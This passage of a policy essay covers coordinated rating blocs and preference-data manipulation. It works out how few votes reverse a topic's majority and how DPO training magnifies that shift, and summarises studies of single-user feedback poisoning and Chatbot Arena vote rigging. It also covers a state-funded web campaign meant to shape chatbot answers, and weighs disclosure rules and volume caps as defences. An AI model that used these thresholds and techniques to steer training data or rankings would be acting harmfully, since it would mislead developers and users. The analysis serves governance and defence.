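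Inaction by a steward is harder to classify. A steward who lacks the staff to look for blocs has neglected the dataset, while one who stops looking because the charity has offered a grant fits the description of corrosive capture. Both would publish the same file, so an outsider would probably need to see the steward's correspondence with the charity to know which had happened.

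## How few contributors can change what a model learns

All four views assume that a bloc can change what a model learns. The number of people needed depends mainly on how many other ratings cover the bloc's topic and how evenly those raters are divided. The size of the whole dataset matters much less, so a campaign that looks negligible among 200,000 ratings can still decide what the model learns about one topic.

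### Reversing a majority

Suppose that every comparison on a topic pairs an answer of kind A with one of kind B. On hens, A might discuss only price, while B also mentions the birds' welfare. Among raters outside the bloc, a fraction p prefer A. The bloc always picks B, and its topic share, the fraction of all judgments on the topic that come from the bloc, is s. (In the formula for over-representation, s was a group's share of the public.) The other raters supply the remaining 1 − s of the judgments, so the measured preference for A is (1 − s)p. B takes the lead when this falls below a half:

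$$(1-s)\,p < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

In votes, the same condition is that the bloc has to add more than A's lead, which is n(2p − 1) if the other raters have made n comparisons.

Suppose a dataset has 200,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them on the topic, and p is 0.6. A has 1,200 votes and B has 800. If a bloc adds 401 comparisons, all favoring B, then B wins by 1,201 to 1,200. The bloc's comparisons are then 16.7% of those on the topic, just over the threshold of one sixth, but only 0.2% of the whole dataset. Twenty-one people could do this with 20 comparisons each.

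The bloc needs a larger share of the judgments on a topic when the other raters agree more. It needs about 2% when p is 0.51, a third when p is 0.75, 44% when p is 0.9, and just over half when the other raters are unanimous.

Results on rare topics are therefore the easiest to reverse. If 140 of the 140,000 conversations in LMArena's 2025 release concerned farm animals, and their raters split 60–40, then 29 extra votes for the minority side would reverse the result. The charity in the hen example sent 300 supporters, but 81 would have been enough.

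### How training magnifies a narrow lead

A one-vote lead would matter little if the trained model copied the raters' proportions, but training with a weak penalty exaggerates them, as in the bereavement example. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analysed the case of two possible answers. Write q for the fraction of ratings that favour B. At the exact optimum, the trained model's odds of giving B are

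$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If the starting model is equally likely to give answer A or B, and the ratings favour B by 55 to 45, the odds become (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and the trained model gives B 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the tenth power is the lowest in the usual range.

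The table applies this to the example of 2,000 comparisons, again with even starting odds and β at 0.1.

| Votes the bloc adds | Its topic share | Ratings that favour B | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| 200 | 9% | 45% | 14% |
| 401 | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 667 | 25% | 55% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 60% | 98% |

The model changes gradually as votes for B are added, so a bloc can have a large effect before it has a majority. After the 401st added vote, the model gives the two answers about equally often. Adding 1,000 votes, or 0.5% of the dataset, turns a model that nearly always gives A into one that nearly always gives B. With β at 0.01, the change is much more abrupt. The model would give B 16% of the time after 380 added votes and 84% after 420.

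The assumption of even starting odds is often false, because the starting model may already favor one answer. If it gave A 99 times in 100, a 55–45 lead for B would produce B only 7% of the time, and the bloc would need about 1,100 votes to bring the model to an even split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever the raters think of it. A bloc therefore has the most influence where the starting model gives both answers about equally often.

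Developers could also reduce the magnification. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in the training formula into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that rewards variety in its answers. In theory, with the variety setting at 1 and even starting odds, a 55–45 split among raters produces the same split in the model's answers. The 667 votes in the table would then raise B from 40% to 55%, instead of from 2% to 88%.

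In their experiments, however, the best results came from settings between this and the standard method. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. Following the majority corrects such errors, but it does harm when people disagree because they hold different values. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which kind of disagreement it is.

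### Fourteen people on beef

One prompt in OpenAI's CoVal dataset asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A weighs the environment, health, ethics and culture, and leaves the decision to the reader. Answer D tells people to stop, on the grounds that cows are sentient and intelligent. Fourteen participants ranked the four answers by personal preference. Thirteen put A above D, and the other did the reverse.

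Twelve more people who preferred D would produce a tie, and a thirteenth would reverse the majority. Their 13 assessments would equal 0.07% of the 18,384 in CoVal, but they would make up 48% of the raters on this prompt because the original group was nearly unanimous.

The only participant who ranked D above A marked all four answers as unacceptable and complained that they discouraged people from eating things they love. Participants also ranked the answers by what would be best for the world, and this person then put A above D, making the count 14 to 0. A dataset that kept only the personal choices would have included a vote for giving up beef from someone who held the opposite view.

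OpenAI recruited CoVal's participants, so a charity could not have just sent 13 people. Hitzig and colleagues also present the dataset mainly as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing how models behave. But the example shows how few people determine each result in a dataset that looks large. CoVal's assessments cover 1,078 prompts, with about 17 people assessing each one. If 17 people split 9 to 8, two more votes for the smaller side would reverse the majority.

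CoVal's written criteria can give a single person even more weight. Hitzig and colleagues score a model's answer by adding up the criteria it meets. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of its number of raters. They chose the root so that each extra rater would add weight, but less than the one before. Only the participant who writes a new criterion rates it, and if they give it +10, it counts for as much as a criterion that 16 people rated at +5 on average.

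### What the count leaves out

The formula treats each topic separately, but reward models apply patterns learned on one topic to others. This could help a bloc if its ratings about beef also change answers about eggs, or hinder it if ordinary visitors' ratings about eggs dilute the effect of its campaign on beef.

A model may learn a different pattern from the one the bloc intended. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in preference models, including reward models, to their training data. On pairs of answers designed to reveal these biases, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of evaluations. If answers that mention hen welfare are usually longer, a bloc that keeps choosing them may partly teach the model to favor long answers.

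Preference training can tolerate many bad labels overall and still be vulnerable to a few hundred on one topic. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted growing fractions of the labels used to train reward models of different sizes. Halving the strength of the reward signal took between a sixth and a third of all labels, which is at least 33,000 in a dataset of 200,000 comparisons. But Wu measured the damage to the signal as a whole, and a bloc needs to change only one topic. The bloc's 401 votes in the example are a tiny part of the dataset but a sixth of the labels on its topic.

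A developer's routine checks would probably miss the change. Developers usually test whether a reward model picks the same answers as people in comparisons held back from training, and Wu found that this measure barely moved even as the signal lost half its strength. A bloc would affect the measure even less. If the model switched from A to B on every question about the topic, its agreement with the other raters on those questions would fall from 60% to 40%. But the topic is only 1% of the dataset, so overall accuracy would drop by 0.2 percentage points.

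The formula also assumes that the other raters have settled preferences, and many don't. In another of Wu's experiments, people compared texts and failed to notice 91% of the cases where the experimenter secretly swapped their choices. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. So a steward can overturn many majorities with an ordinary decision about data quality, even without a bloc. Careless or indifferent raters also tend to push p towards a half, where a small bloc has the most influence.

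When nobody else rates a subject, n is zero and the formula requires a bloc of one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that a single user with no special access could use ordinary feedback to make lasting changes to a model's behaviour for everyone. The changes included treating invented facts as true, producing false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. This is a different danger from a campaign on a public controversy, where thousands of other people may have rated the same kind of answer.

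Later training may weaken a bloc's effect on a model, as it weakened the effect of the documents about animals in CaML's experiments. It may also leave the effect unchanged if the later data doesn't cover the subject. The arithmetic shows how many votes would change the ratings, but it is only a rough guide to what a finished chatbot would say.

### Groups that coordinate their data

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied a more general version of the problem in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, with gig workers in mind. A fraction α of the people on a platform form a collective and alter their own records according to a shared plan. The company trains its system on the mixture of altered and unaltered records. The collective's success, S(α), is how often the system behaves as the members wanted, and the critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a chosen level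 of success.

"Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning" tests its theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing site, training a language model more than 2,000 times to label each CV with IT skills. When members of a collective could change both their CVs and the skill labels, altering fewer than 100 CVs gave near-perfect success. When they could change only the CVs, they needed to alter a few hundred.

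A collective has to outweigh the strongest competing pattern in everyone else's data. Hardt and colleagues confirmed this by scrambling some of the other labels, which allowed a smaller collective to succeed. In a preference dataset, the competing pattern is the majority for A, and it is weakest when p is close to a half. Hardt and colleagues also found that a smaller collective was enough to influence better-trained models, so a developer can't rely on careful training for protection.

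The figure of 100 in 30,000 doesn't carry over directly to ratings. The collective had a narrow target that other people's CVs hardly affected, while a bloc that rates answers about nuclear power competes with everyone else who rates them. In addition, both Hardt and colleagues and the researchers who extended their work to several groups studied systems that sort items into categories.

According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), a collective's success depends on its absolute size as well as its share of the data, because a larger group can pool more information and choose a better plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that errors in carrying out a plan, especially errors in the labels, weaken a collective, and that organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit a bigger one.

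In ratings, a poorly coordinated bloc needs more votes to get the same result. If a quarter of its votes go to A, through carelessness or because some members honestly prefer it, each of those votes cancels one for B. The bloc in the example would then need just over 800 votes instead of 401. A charity that lets its members disagree with its guidance would therefore need more votes than one that doesn't.

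Collectives can also interfere with one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that two groups that each succeeded almost 100% of the time when acting alone could fall to nearly 25% when other groups acted at the same time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, explain when this happens. Groups that want the same result combine their weight, while groups whose aims don't overlap each have only their own. Groups of equal size that want incompatible results for the same cases remove one another's guarantee of success.

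Battiloro and colleagues simulated four groups that together controlled 40% of a dataset of city climate projects. When the groups were of similar size and shared a goal, the guaranteed success rate averaged 97%. It was close to zero when they pursued different goals. The researchers also trained real classifiers on data that two groups had altered, and the success rate was at least as high as guaranteed in 118 of 120 tests. But in more than a quarter of those tests, the guarantee was too weak to rule out any success rate.

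These results give pluralists some support. Suppose that egg producers answer the bloc's 401 votes for B with 401 votes for A. The ratings then favour A by 1,601 to 1,201, or 57%, close to the original 60%. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives A 95% of the time, compared with 98% if neither side had organised. An opposing bloc of equal size therefore undoes nearly all the damage, provided that it votes before the developers train the model. The results also suggest why alliances matter. Four charities with 101 votes each could together give B a majority on the topic, though none could alone.

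The theory assumes that the members of a collective are a random sample of the population until they start to coordinate. This assumption fits campaigns badly, because animal advocates join because they already differ from other people. Battiloro and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when such differences are modest, but with a larger margin of error.

### Moving a model up the rankings

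Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena, the best-known open-enrolment dataset. Both used copies of about 1.7 million past votes and did not interfere with the real site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose researchers worked with Arena's developers, estimates that changing the rankings significantly takes roughly a thousand votes. Moving one of the top five models by a single place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but the number ranged from 163 to 3,125. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom, which had received fewer votes, were easier to move. Because the site chooses models at random, someone would have to ask tens of thousands of questions to cast a few hundred useful votes.

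*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach that could raise a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes. In a larger demonstration, a model climbed 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up by one. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gains were between three and five places.

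Neither study measured an effect on training. A ranking is also more sensitive to a few votes than a trained model is, since two models swap places as soon as one's score passes the other's. But the votes can end up in public releases, and a company that voted for its own model regardless of quality would record false preferences for that model's style.

Close rankings can change without any manipulation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place.

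| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues picked the most influential votes in hindsight. Fragility mostly reflects how close the leading competitors are, and the basketball result shows that it isn't limited to chatbots or amateur voters. Expert raters and carefully designed questions probably made MT-bench less fragile, though it also compared only six models.

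Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding a login and CAPTCHAs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimates that manipulating the ranking would cost about 440 US dollars with no defences, and considerably more with them. Its researchers concede that nobody could fully stop a rich attacker, who could hire real people to vote. They also warn that a login might change how people use the site, since some behave differently when they aren't anonymous. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.

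These defences target fake accounts and votes for a favoured model. An honest bloc would pass nearly all of them, because its members are real people who care about hens, not any company's model. The defences also don't change how votes are counted, unlike strategyproof training, which aims to remove the incentive to misreport preferences.

Min and colleagues also tested several defences. Suspending users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of rigging. Checks for unusual voting patterns caught some forms and missed others. The researchers also tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record, such as a vote for a model that usually loses to its opponent. Even under the strictest version of this rule, rigging still moved a model up six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

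Discarding surprising votes can also discard honest ones, because people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, two such votes decided first place. In each, a visitor preferred an answer from a model ranked below fortieth to one from a model near the top. A strict filter would probably have removed both votes.

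## Does disclosure reach the people who need it?

Technical defences mostly fail to detect an honest bloc, so a steward has to ask contributors about it. The second view depends on a disclosure rule, which requires contributors to declare who organised or paid for their ratings. But a declaration helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

### From a charity's website to a chatbot's answer

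Suppose the animal charity announces its rating evening on its website, names its largest donor and sends 300 members to rate answers about hens. The steward may still not see the announcement, and none of Arena's voting options records who asked a visitor to come. The steward could add a question to the voting page, but many members won't know who funds the charity. Its organisers do, so it makes more sense to put the duty to disclose on them than on each rater.

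A steward who hears about the evening may not pass the information on in a form developers can use. Suppose the steward mentions it in a blog post, then publishes a file in which each row contains a prompt, two answers and a vote. A developer who reads the post learns that 300 votes came from a campaign, but can't identify those votes in the file.

Even if the steward labels the rows, the label can disappear in training. The DPO formula has no term for a sponsor, so the label matters only if the developer acts on it, for example by training the model with and without the charity's votes and comparing the results. Developers also combine datasets, as NVIDIA did with the Arena votes, and may drop any column that the other datasets lack. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained on answers that a reward model had picked, so there were no individual votes left to label.

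A user who asks which eggs to buy is the least likely to hear about the charity. The model's answer reflects many thousands of judgments, and nobody can easily tell how much 300 of them affected its wording. A developer could list declared campaigns in the model's documentation, but few users would read it. For ratings, disclosure therefore has to work mainly through stewards and developers, who can act on users' behalf.

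### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The closest current test of such a declaration involves web pages rather than preference ratings. In August 2025, Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X through Havas, a French advertising group. Clock Tower X is an American firm led by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Israel was paying for web pages meant to change how chatbots such as ChatGPT present it.

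The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 generally requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label their material. Clock Tower X registered in September 2025. Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) put the first contract, which ran to the end of that year, at 6 million US dollars. *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a December update expanded it to 9 million. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) lists seven further monthly payments of 4.5 million from April to October 2026, totaling 31.5 million.

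In July 2026 the investigative outlet Drop Site News put the total at 46.5 million, the sum of all three figures. If the 9 million already includes the first 6 million, as Shaw's description suggests, the total is 40.5 million. The money also paid for more than chatbot work. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, mentions AI-generated texts, conservative media and approaches to influencers. So even with public filings, it is hard to tell how much Israel spent to influence AI.

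By spring 2026, Clock Tower X had set up at least 11 websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The sites have names such as Fact Signal, Justorium and Cognitura, and at first glance they look like independent organisations, but each carries a notice of who is behind it. The same kind of notice appears in the firm's *Calendar List View Export* (2026), a record of social media posts that it filed with the Justice Department. The notice describes the material as "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel".

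Parscale told the Washington Examiner that its reporters had not "uncovered" anything, because his firm's filings already disclosed the sites. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said it was ethical to make sure AI systems represent accurate information. His firm invests in Market Brew, which helped design the content. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, argues that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that his work only makes a client's facts easier for the system to retrieve.

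Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. He objects to the method itself, so better disclosure wouldn't answer him. The firm's disclosure was also thin. Responsible Statecraft noted that it gave the purpose as a campaign against antisemitism and revealed little about the firm's messages. Five months later, Shaw reported, the firm was using its sites to defend the bombing of Iran.

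Still, the law helped reporters who knew where to look. The filings gave them the contract's aims and most of its prices, which they would otherwise have struggled to get.

### What the chatbots passed on

Several newsrooms tested whether the sites appeared in chatbots' answers. Drop Site also checked whether the chatbots mentioned Israel's role. *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (Correio do Brasil, 2026) carries Drop Site's report in Portuguese, and NoonPost describes another test.

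| Tester and date | Chatbots | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | various prompts | no citations of the sites |
| Axios, April 2026 | ChatGPT | about Israel and Hamas, in wording from one of the sites | no citations of the sites |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Perplexity | whether more military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States | "yes", with a Clock Tower X site, Allyvia, as the main source |
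| Drop Site, July 2026 | Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity | benefits of technological cooperation with Israel | Clock Tower X sites among the sources |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot | latest news on Paxpoint, a Clock Tower X site | the first three mentioned the link to Israel; Perplexity and Copilot did not |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The two earlier tests found nothing, but neither included Perplexity or Copilot. Only Gemini gave different results, and those tests were months apart. Answers also vary from one session to the next, and none of the testers published a rate based on many attempts. How a chatbot selects sources can also change without explanation. Lawfare reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% in August 2026, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why.

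The question about Paxpoint was an easy test of the notice because it named the site. Someone who asks about military cooperation names no site, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a notice. A Perplexity spokesperson told Drop Site that the service provides links so people can go to the original text and reach their own conclusions. A user would have to open Allyvia and scroll to the bottom to learn of Israel's role that way. Few people seem to do so, as most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which reprints the start of Drop Site's report.

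Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis concluded that the campaign was working. The tests show that the campaign's pages reached some answers, but not that they changed what the chatbots would otherwise have written. NoonPost points out that measuring this effect would require asking the same question many times, with the source available and with it blocked.

A notice is even easier to lose if the pages become training data. Drop Site found 912 copies of pages from the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, between January and June 2026. Developers commonly strip menus and repeated footers from archived pages before training, which could remove the Clock Tower X notice at the foot of the page. A model could then learn an article's claims without learning who paid for them. But a copy in the archive doesn't prove that any company trained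 on it. Drop Site also asked chatbots questions that didn't appear to trigger a web search. It found signs of the network's information in answers from Gemini and Copilot, but not in those from ChatGPT or Claude, and couldn't tell where the information came from.

In another Israeli campaign, a company declared its work to the US government, but a website it worked on misled readers about its funding. Piro, a New York media company, registered under FARA in June 2026 for work it was doing through Havas for Israel's government advertising agency. The work included a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The site originally claimed to have no external funding, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine, and it published 124 "research papers" in nine days that August. It now names its funders. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic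 Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a disclosure at the foot of every page, though the site doesn't name its researchers. In Politico's tests, as summarised by NoonPost, ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited the institute in reply to neutral questions.

### Lobbying registers

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person counts as a client's lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. As of January 2025, a lobbying firm doesn't have to register a client who pays it 3,500 dollars or less a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists doesn't have to register if it spends 16,000 dollars or less a quarter on lobbying.

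Limits like these would miss most rating campaigns. The broadband industry paid about 50 cents each for its net neutrality comments, and at that price 3,500 dollars would buy 7,000 ratings. In the earlier example, 401 extra votes reversed the majority on a topic with 2,000 comparisons. A disclosure rule for ratings should therefore base its threshold on the number of judgments on a topic.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of lobbyists' filings every year. It has regularly found that more than nine in ten new registrants file the activity reports they owe, and that most can produce records to support the income or spending they declare. Lobbyists are less careful about listing their former government jobs, and in recent years roughly a fifth or more of reports have left some out. GAO's mandate doesn't include finding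 lobbyists who never registered, so a high compliance rate is little evidence of how many people avoid registering.

The act also leaves out "grassroots" lobbying, in which a sponsor pays a firm to get members of the public to contact officials. A rating drive is more like this than like a lobbyist's meeting with a senator. A reform bill included a clause that would have made firms report grassroots lobbying, but the Senate removed the clause in 2007.

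Organisations generally have to join the European Union's Transparency Register before they can meet European commissioners or the most senior officials, and they must disclose details such as their clients and estimated lobbying costs. If they break the rules, they can lose their registration and this access. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the register provides useful but limited information, partly because it mostly excludes emails, phone calls and meetings with lower-ranking staff. A steward could similarly refuse bulk contributions from groups that haven't declared them, but this would be hard to enforce on a site like the French government's arena, where nobody needs an account.

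### Wikipedia's rules on pay and recruitment

Since 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. They can do so on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the short note that accompanies an edit. The note links the disclosure to the exact words the client paid for, which a general notice on a website can't do.

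In 2015, volunteers on English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles in an investigation called Orangemoody. The accounts' operators had not disclosed that businesses and artists were paying them to publish or protect articles. The disclosure rule gave the volunteers clear grounds for acting, but didn't help them find the accounts. They did that by comparing articles, editing patterns and technical data, whereas a dataset steward who suspects a bloc of raters has no articles to compare.

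Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing, or recruiting people to join a discussion, allows editors to tell others about a discussion if they send only a few notices, word them neutrally, post them openly and don't choose recipients for their opinions. The charity's rating evening would meet the condition on openness but not the one on recipients, since the charity invited people who already cared about hens. On this point, the guideline is closer to the third view than to the second.

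When editors suspect canvassing, they can add a note beside a newcomer's comment. The person who closes the discussion sees the note with the comment and can weigh the argument accordingly. This works only because that person reads the comments before deciding.

Few readers open an article's edit history, and a developer who trains on the article's text usually receives neither the history nor the discussion page. A paid editor can therefore follow every disclosure rule without the client being identified in the training data.

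### Honest groups declare first

The charity's organiser could fill in a disclosure form in a few minutes. A public list of campaigns would help opponents. The egg farmer, who had no way of learning about the charity's evening, could look it up and organise a response before the next release.

Disclosure should also let people discount what a sponsor tells them, but they may not discount enough. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't fully correct for it. A developer can discount a set of votes by an exact amount, but still has to decide what that amount should be.

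A more serious problem is that honest groups are the first to comply. FARA gave Parscale's firm a reason to label its sites, but it has much less power over people who work covertly from abroad. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl also contains material from the Pravda network, a group of websites that has published millions of pieces of pro-Kremlin propaganda.

Discarding declared votes can make a dataset less accurate. In the example of 2,000 comparisons, two opposing blocs of 401 votes nearly cancelled each other out. If only the charity had declared its bloc and a developer deleted those votes, support for answer A, the egg producers' choice, would rise from 57% to 67%, further from the original 60%. The next charity would also have a good reason not to declare its votes.

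The steward would do better to treat the declaration as a warning about the topic. The steward could look for undeclared votes on either side, or pay a small balanced panel to rate the same answers. The charity could then declare its evening without expecting to lose all its votes.

### What a declaration should contain

A developer could do little with a line such as "paid for by an animal charity." The table shows a fuller declaration for the charity's evening.

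| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser and funders | the charity; a foundation that paid for the evening | identifies the original source of the money |
| Aim | more mention of hen welfare in answers about eggs | tells developers which answers to test |
| Recruitment and pay | email to members; no payment | shows whether the raters already shared a view |
| Instructions | full text of the email | helps show whether members made separate judgments |
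| Scale | 300 people; 300 votes; one evening | lets the steward calculate the bloc's topic share |
| Batch code | the same code on all 300 rows | lets developers find the votes |
| Responsible person | the charity's campaign manager | gives the steward someone to ask about errors |

The batch code is the most important item, because without it a developer can't connect the rest of the declaration to any votes. It identifies the campaign, not the individual, so members of an unpopular group wouldn't have to reveal their names. The steward could use the dataset's licence to require developers to keep the code, including when they merge datasets. Developers who train a reward model on the votes could then list the codes in the model's documentation.

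The rule must also specify how far back to trace the money, the question that Chevron's payment raised. One solution is to require disclosure of anyone who gave money for the campaign itself and any donor who supplies a large share of the organiser's budget. The second requirement matters because a sponsor can easily describe a payment as general support. A donor who splits the money between several charities could still stay below the limit.

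Organisers should also have to update a declaration when their aims change, as Clock Tower X's aims apparently did when its sites turned to Iran. The steward needs the final declaration before publishing the data, because developers may download a release on its first day and never check for corrections.

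## Do volume caps restore balance or silence minorities?

A steward who finds the charity's batch code on 401 votes must decide how many of them to count, even after the charity has declared its campaign. People who hold the third view would apply a volume cap, which limits how much one person, organisation or bloc may contribute or how much their contributions count. Whether a cap works depends on what it limits and how much the steward knows about the raters.

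### Ways to limit a bloc

In the earlier example, 2,000 comparisons on a topic split 1,200 to 800 in favour of answer A, and a bloc's 401 votes gave B the lead. The table shows the smallest bloc that could still put B ahead under different rules.

| Rule | Smallest bloc that puts B ahead | What the steward must know |
|---|---|---|
| 50 votes per person | 9 people | which accounts belong to the same person |
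| one vote per person | 401 people | which accounts belong to the same person |
| 10% of the topic per organisation | two organisations with 401 votes between them, such as 201 and 200 | who organised each vote |
| 10% of the topic per bloc | none | who coordinates with whom |
| one point per person, divided among that person's votes | 201 people, if other raters cast two votes each | which accounts belong to the same person |
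| reweighting to match the public | none, if the weights are accurate | the raters' relevant traits, and the public's |

A generous limit per person has little effect, since nine volunteers can easily cast 50 votes each. A strict limit would exclude much of an open project's data, because projects like OpenAssistant depend on a few enthusiasts. The steward could reduce that loss by limiting each person's votes on any one topic but not their total.

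A cap on topic share limits the fraction of a topic's ratings that one group can supply, and that fraction decides the result. With a 10% cap, only 222 of the charity's votes would count, about one for every nine from other people. A would keep 54% of the ratings. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give A 83% of the time, compared with 98% without the bloc. The same cap would not protect a majority smaller than about 56% among the other raters.

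If the steward applies the cap to each organisation separately, the charity can found a sister group and double its allowance. The steward can treat the two as one bloc only if it knows that they coordinate, and it can't tell this from the votes. In practice it would rely mostly on declarations. The charity would lose 179 votes because it submitted a declaration, while a company that didn't submit one would lose none.

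Reweighting keeps every rating but changes how much each one counts. In the hen example, people who care about hens were a tenth of the public but supplied 400 of the 1,300 ratings. Counting each of their ratings as a quarter of one would bring support for the welfare answer back from 58% to 46%. It would also reduce the influence of the 100 people who cared about hens and came without prompting from the charity. The steward would also need to know who cares about hens. Pollsters can weight by age or education because census data give them the right proportions, but those data don't cover concern for hens.

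Weights can also give one person a lot of influence over the result. In 2016, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois counted for about 30 times as much as the average respondent in a national poll on the American presidential election, because the poll had so few young black men.

Other counting rules reduce the value of extra votes. Suppose each rater has one point to divide among all their votes on the topic, and the original 2,000 votes came from 1,000 people. If 21 members of the charity cast the 401 extra votes, they add only 21 points to B, and A still leads 600 to 421. But someone who carefully judges 500 pairs then has no more influence than a visitor who judges one.

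### Eurovision's vote limit

The Eurovision Song Contest recently tightened its limit on votes per person after a government campaign. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, runs the contest. Viewers pay for each vote. The song with the most votes in a country gets 12 points from that country's public, regardless of its margin. Professional juries award a second set of points.

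In 2025 each Eurovision viewer could vote up to 20 times. In Eurovision News Spotlight's *Israeli government agency paid for adverts targeting Eurovision Song Contest public vote*, the EBU's own fact-checkers found videos of the Israeli singer, Yuval Raphael, that were aimed at 35 countries and each reminded viewers that they could vote 20 times. Israel won the public vote and came second overall.

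Spain's results show how much repeat voting could matter. ESC Insight (2025) puts the total vote in the Spanish final at 142,688. According to a New York Times analysis summarised by ESCToday, about 47,570 votes went to Israel and 9,620 to second-placed Ukraine. Just 482 people voting 20 times each would have beaten Ukraine's total.

Alkobi Fishman (2026), writing on a Times of Israel blog, calls this arithmetic true but misleading, because the same could be said of every contestant. She is right that it gives only a minimum number of voters. Israel's total could have come from 2,379 people voting 20 times or from 47,570 people voting once. Ynet's *How Israel ‘co-opted’ Eurovision*, a longer account of the newspaper's investigation, says there is no evidence that Israel used bots or covert tactics. It adds that the EBU keeps full vote totals secret even from participating broadcasters. But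 Alkobi Fishman's point also shows that the 20-vote limit is weak, since members of any well-organised group could each have used all 20 votes.

The EBU responded with new rules for 2026 that halved the limit to ten votes per payment method, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the rules also discourage "disproportionate promotion campaigns", especially by governments. Broadcasters and artists may not take part in outside campaigns that could affect the result. The EBU (2025) said that a large majority of its members had agreed on 4 December to go ahead with these safeguards and hold no further vote on who could participate. Broadcasters in Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain then boycotted the contest over Israel's participation.

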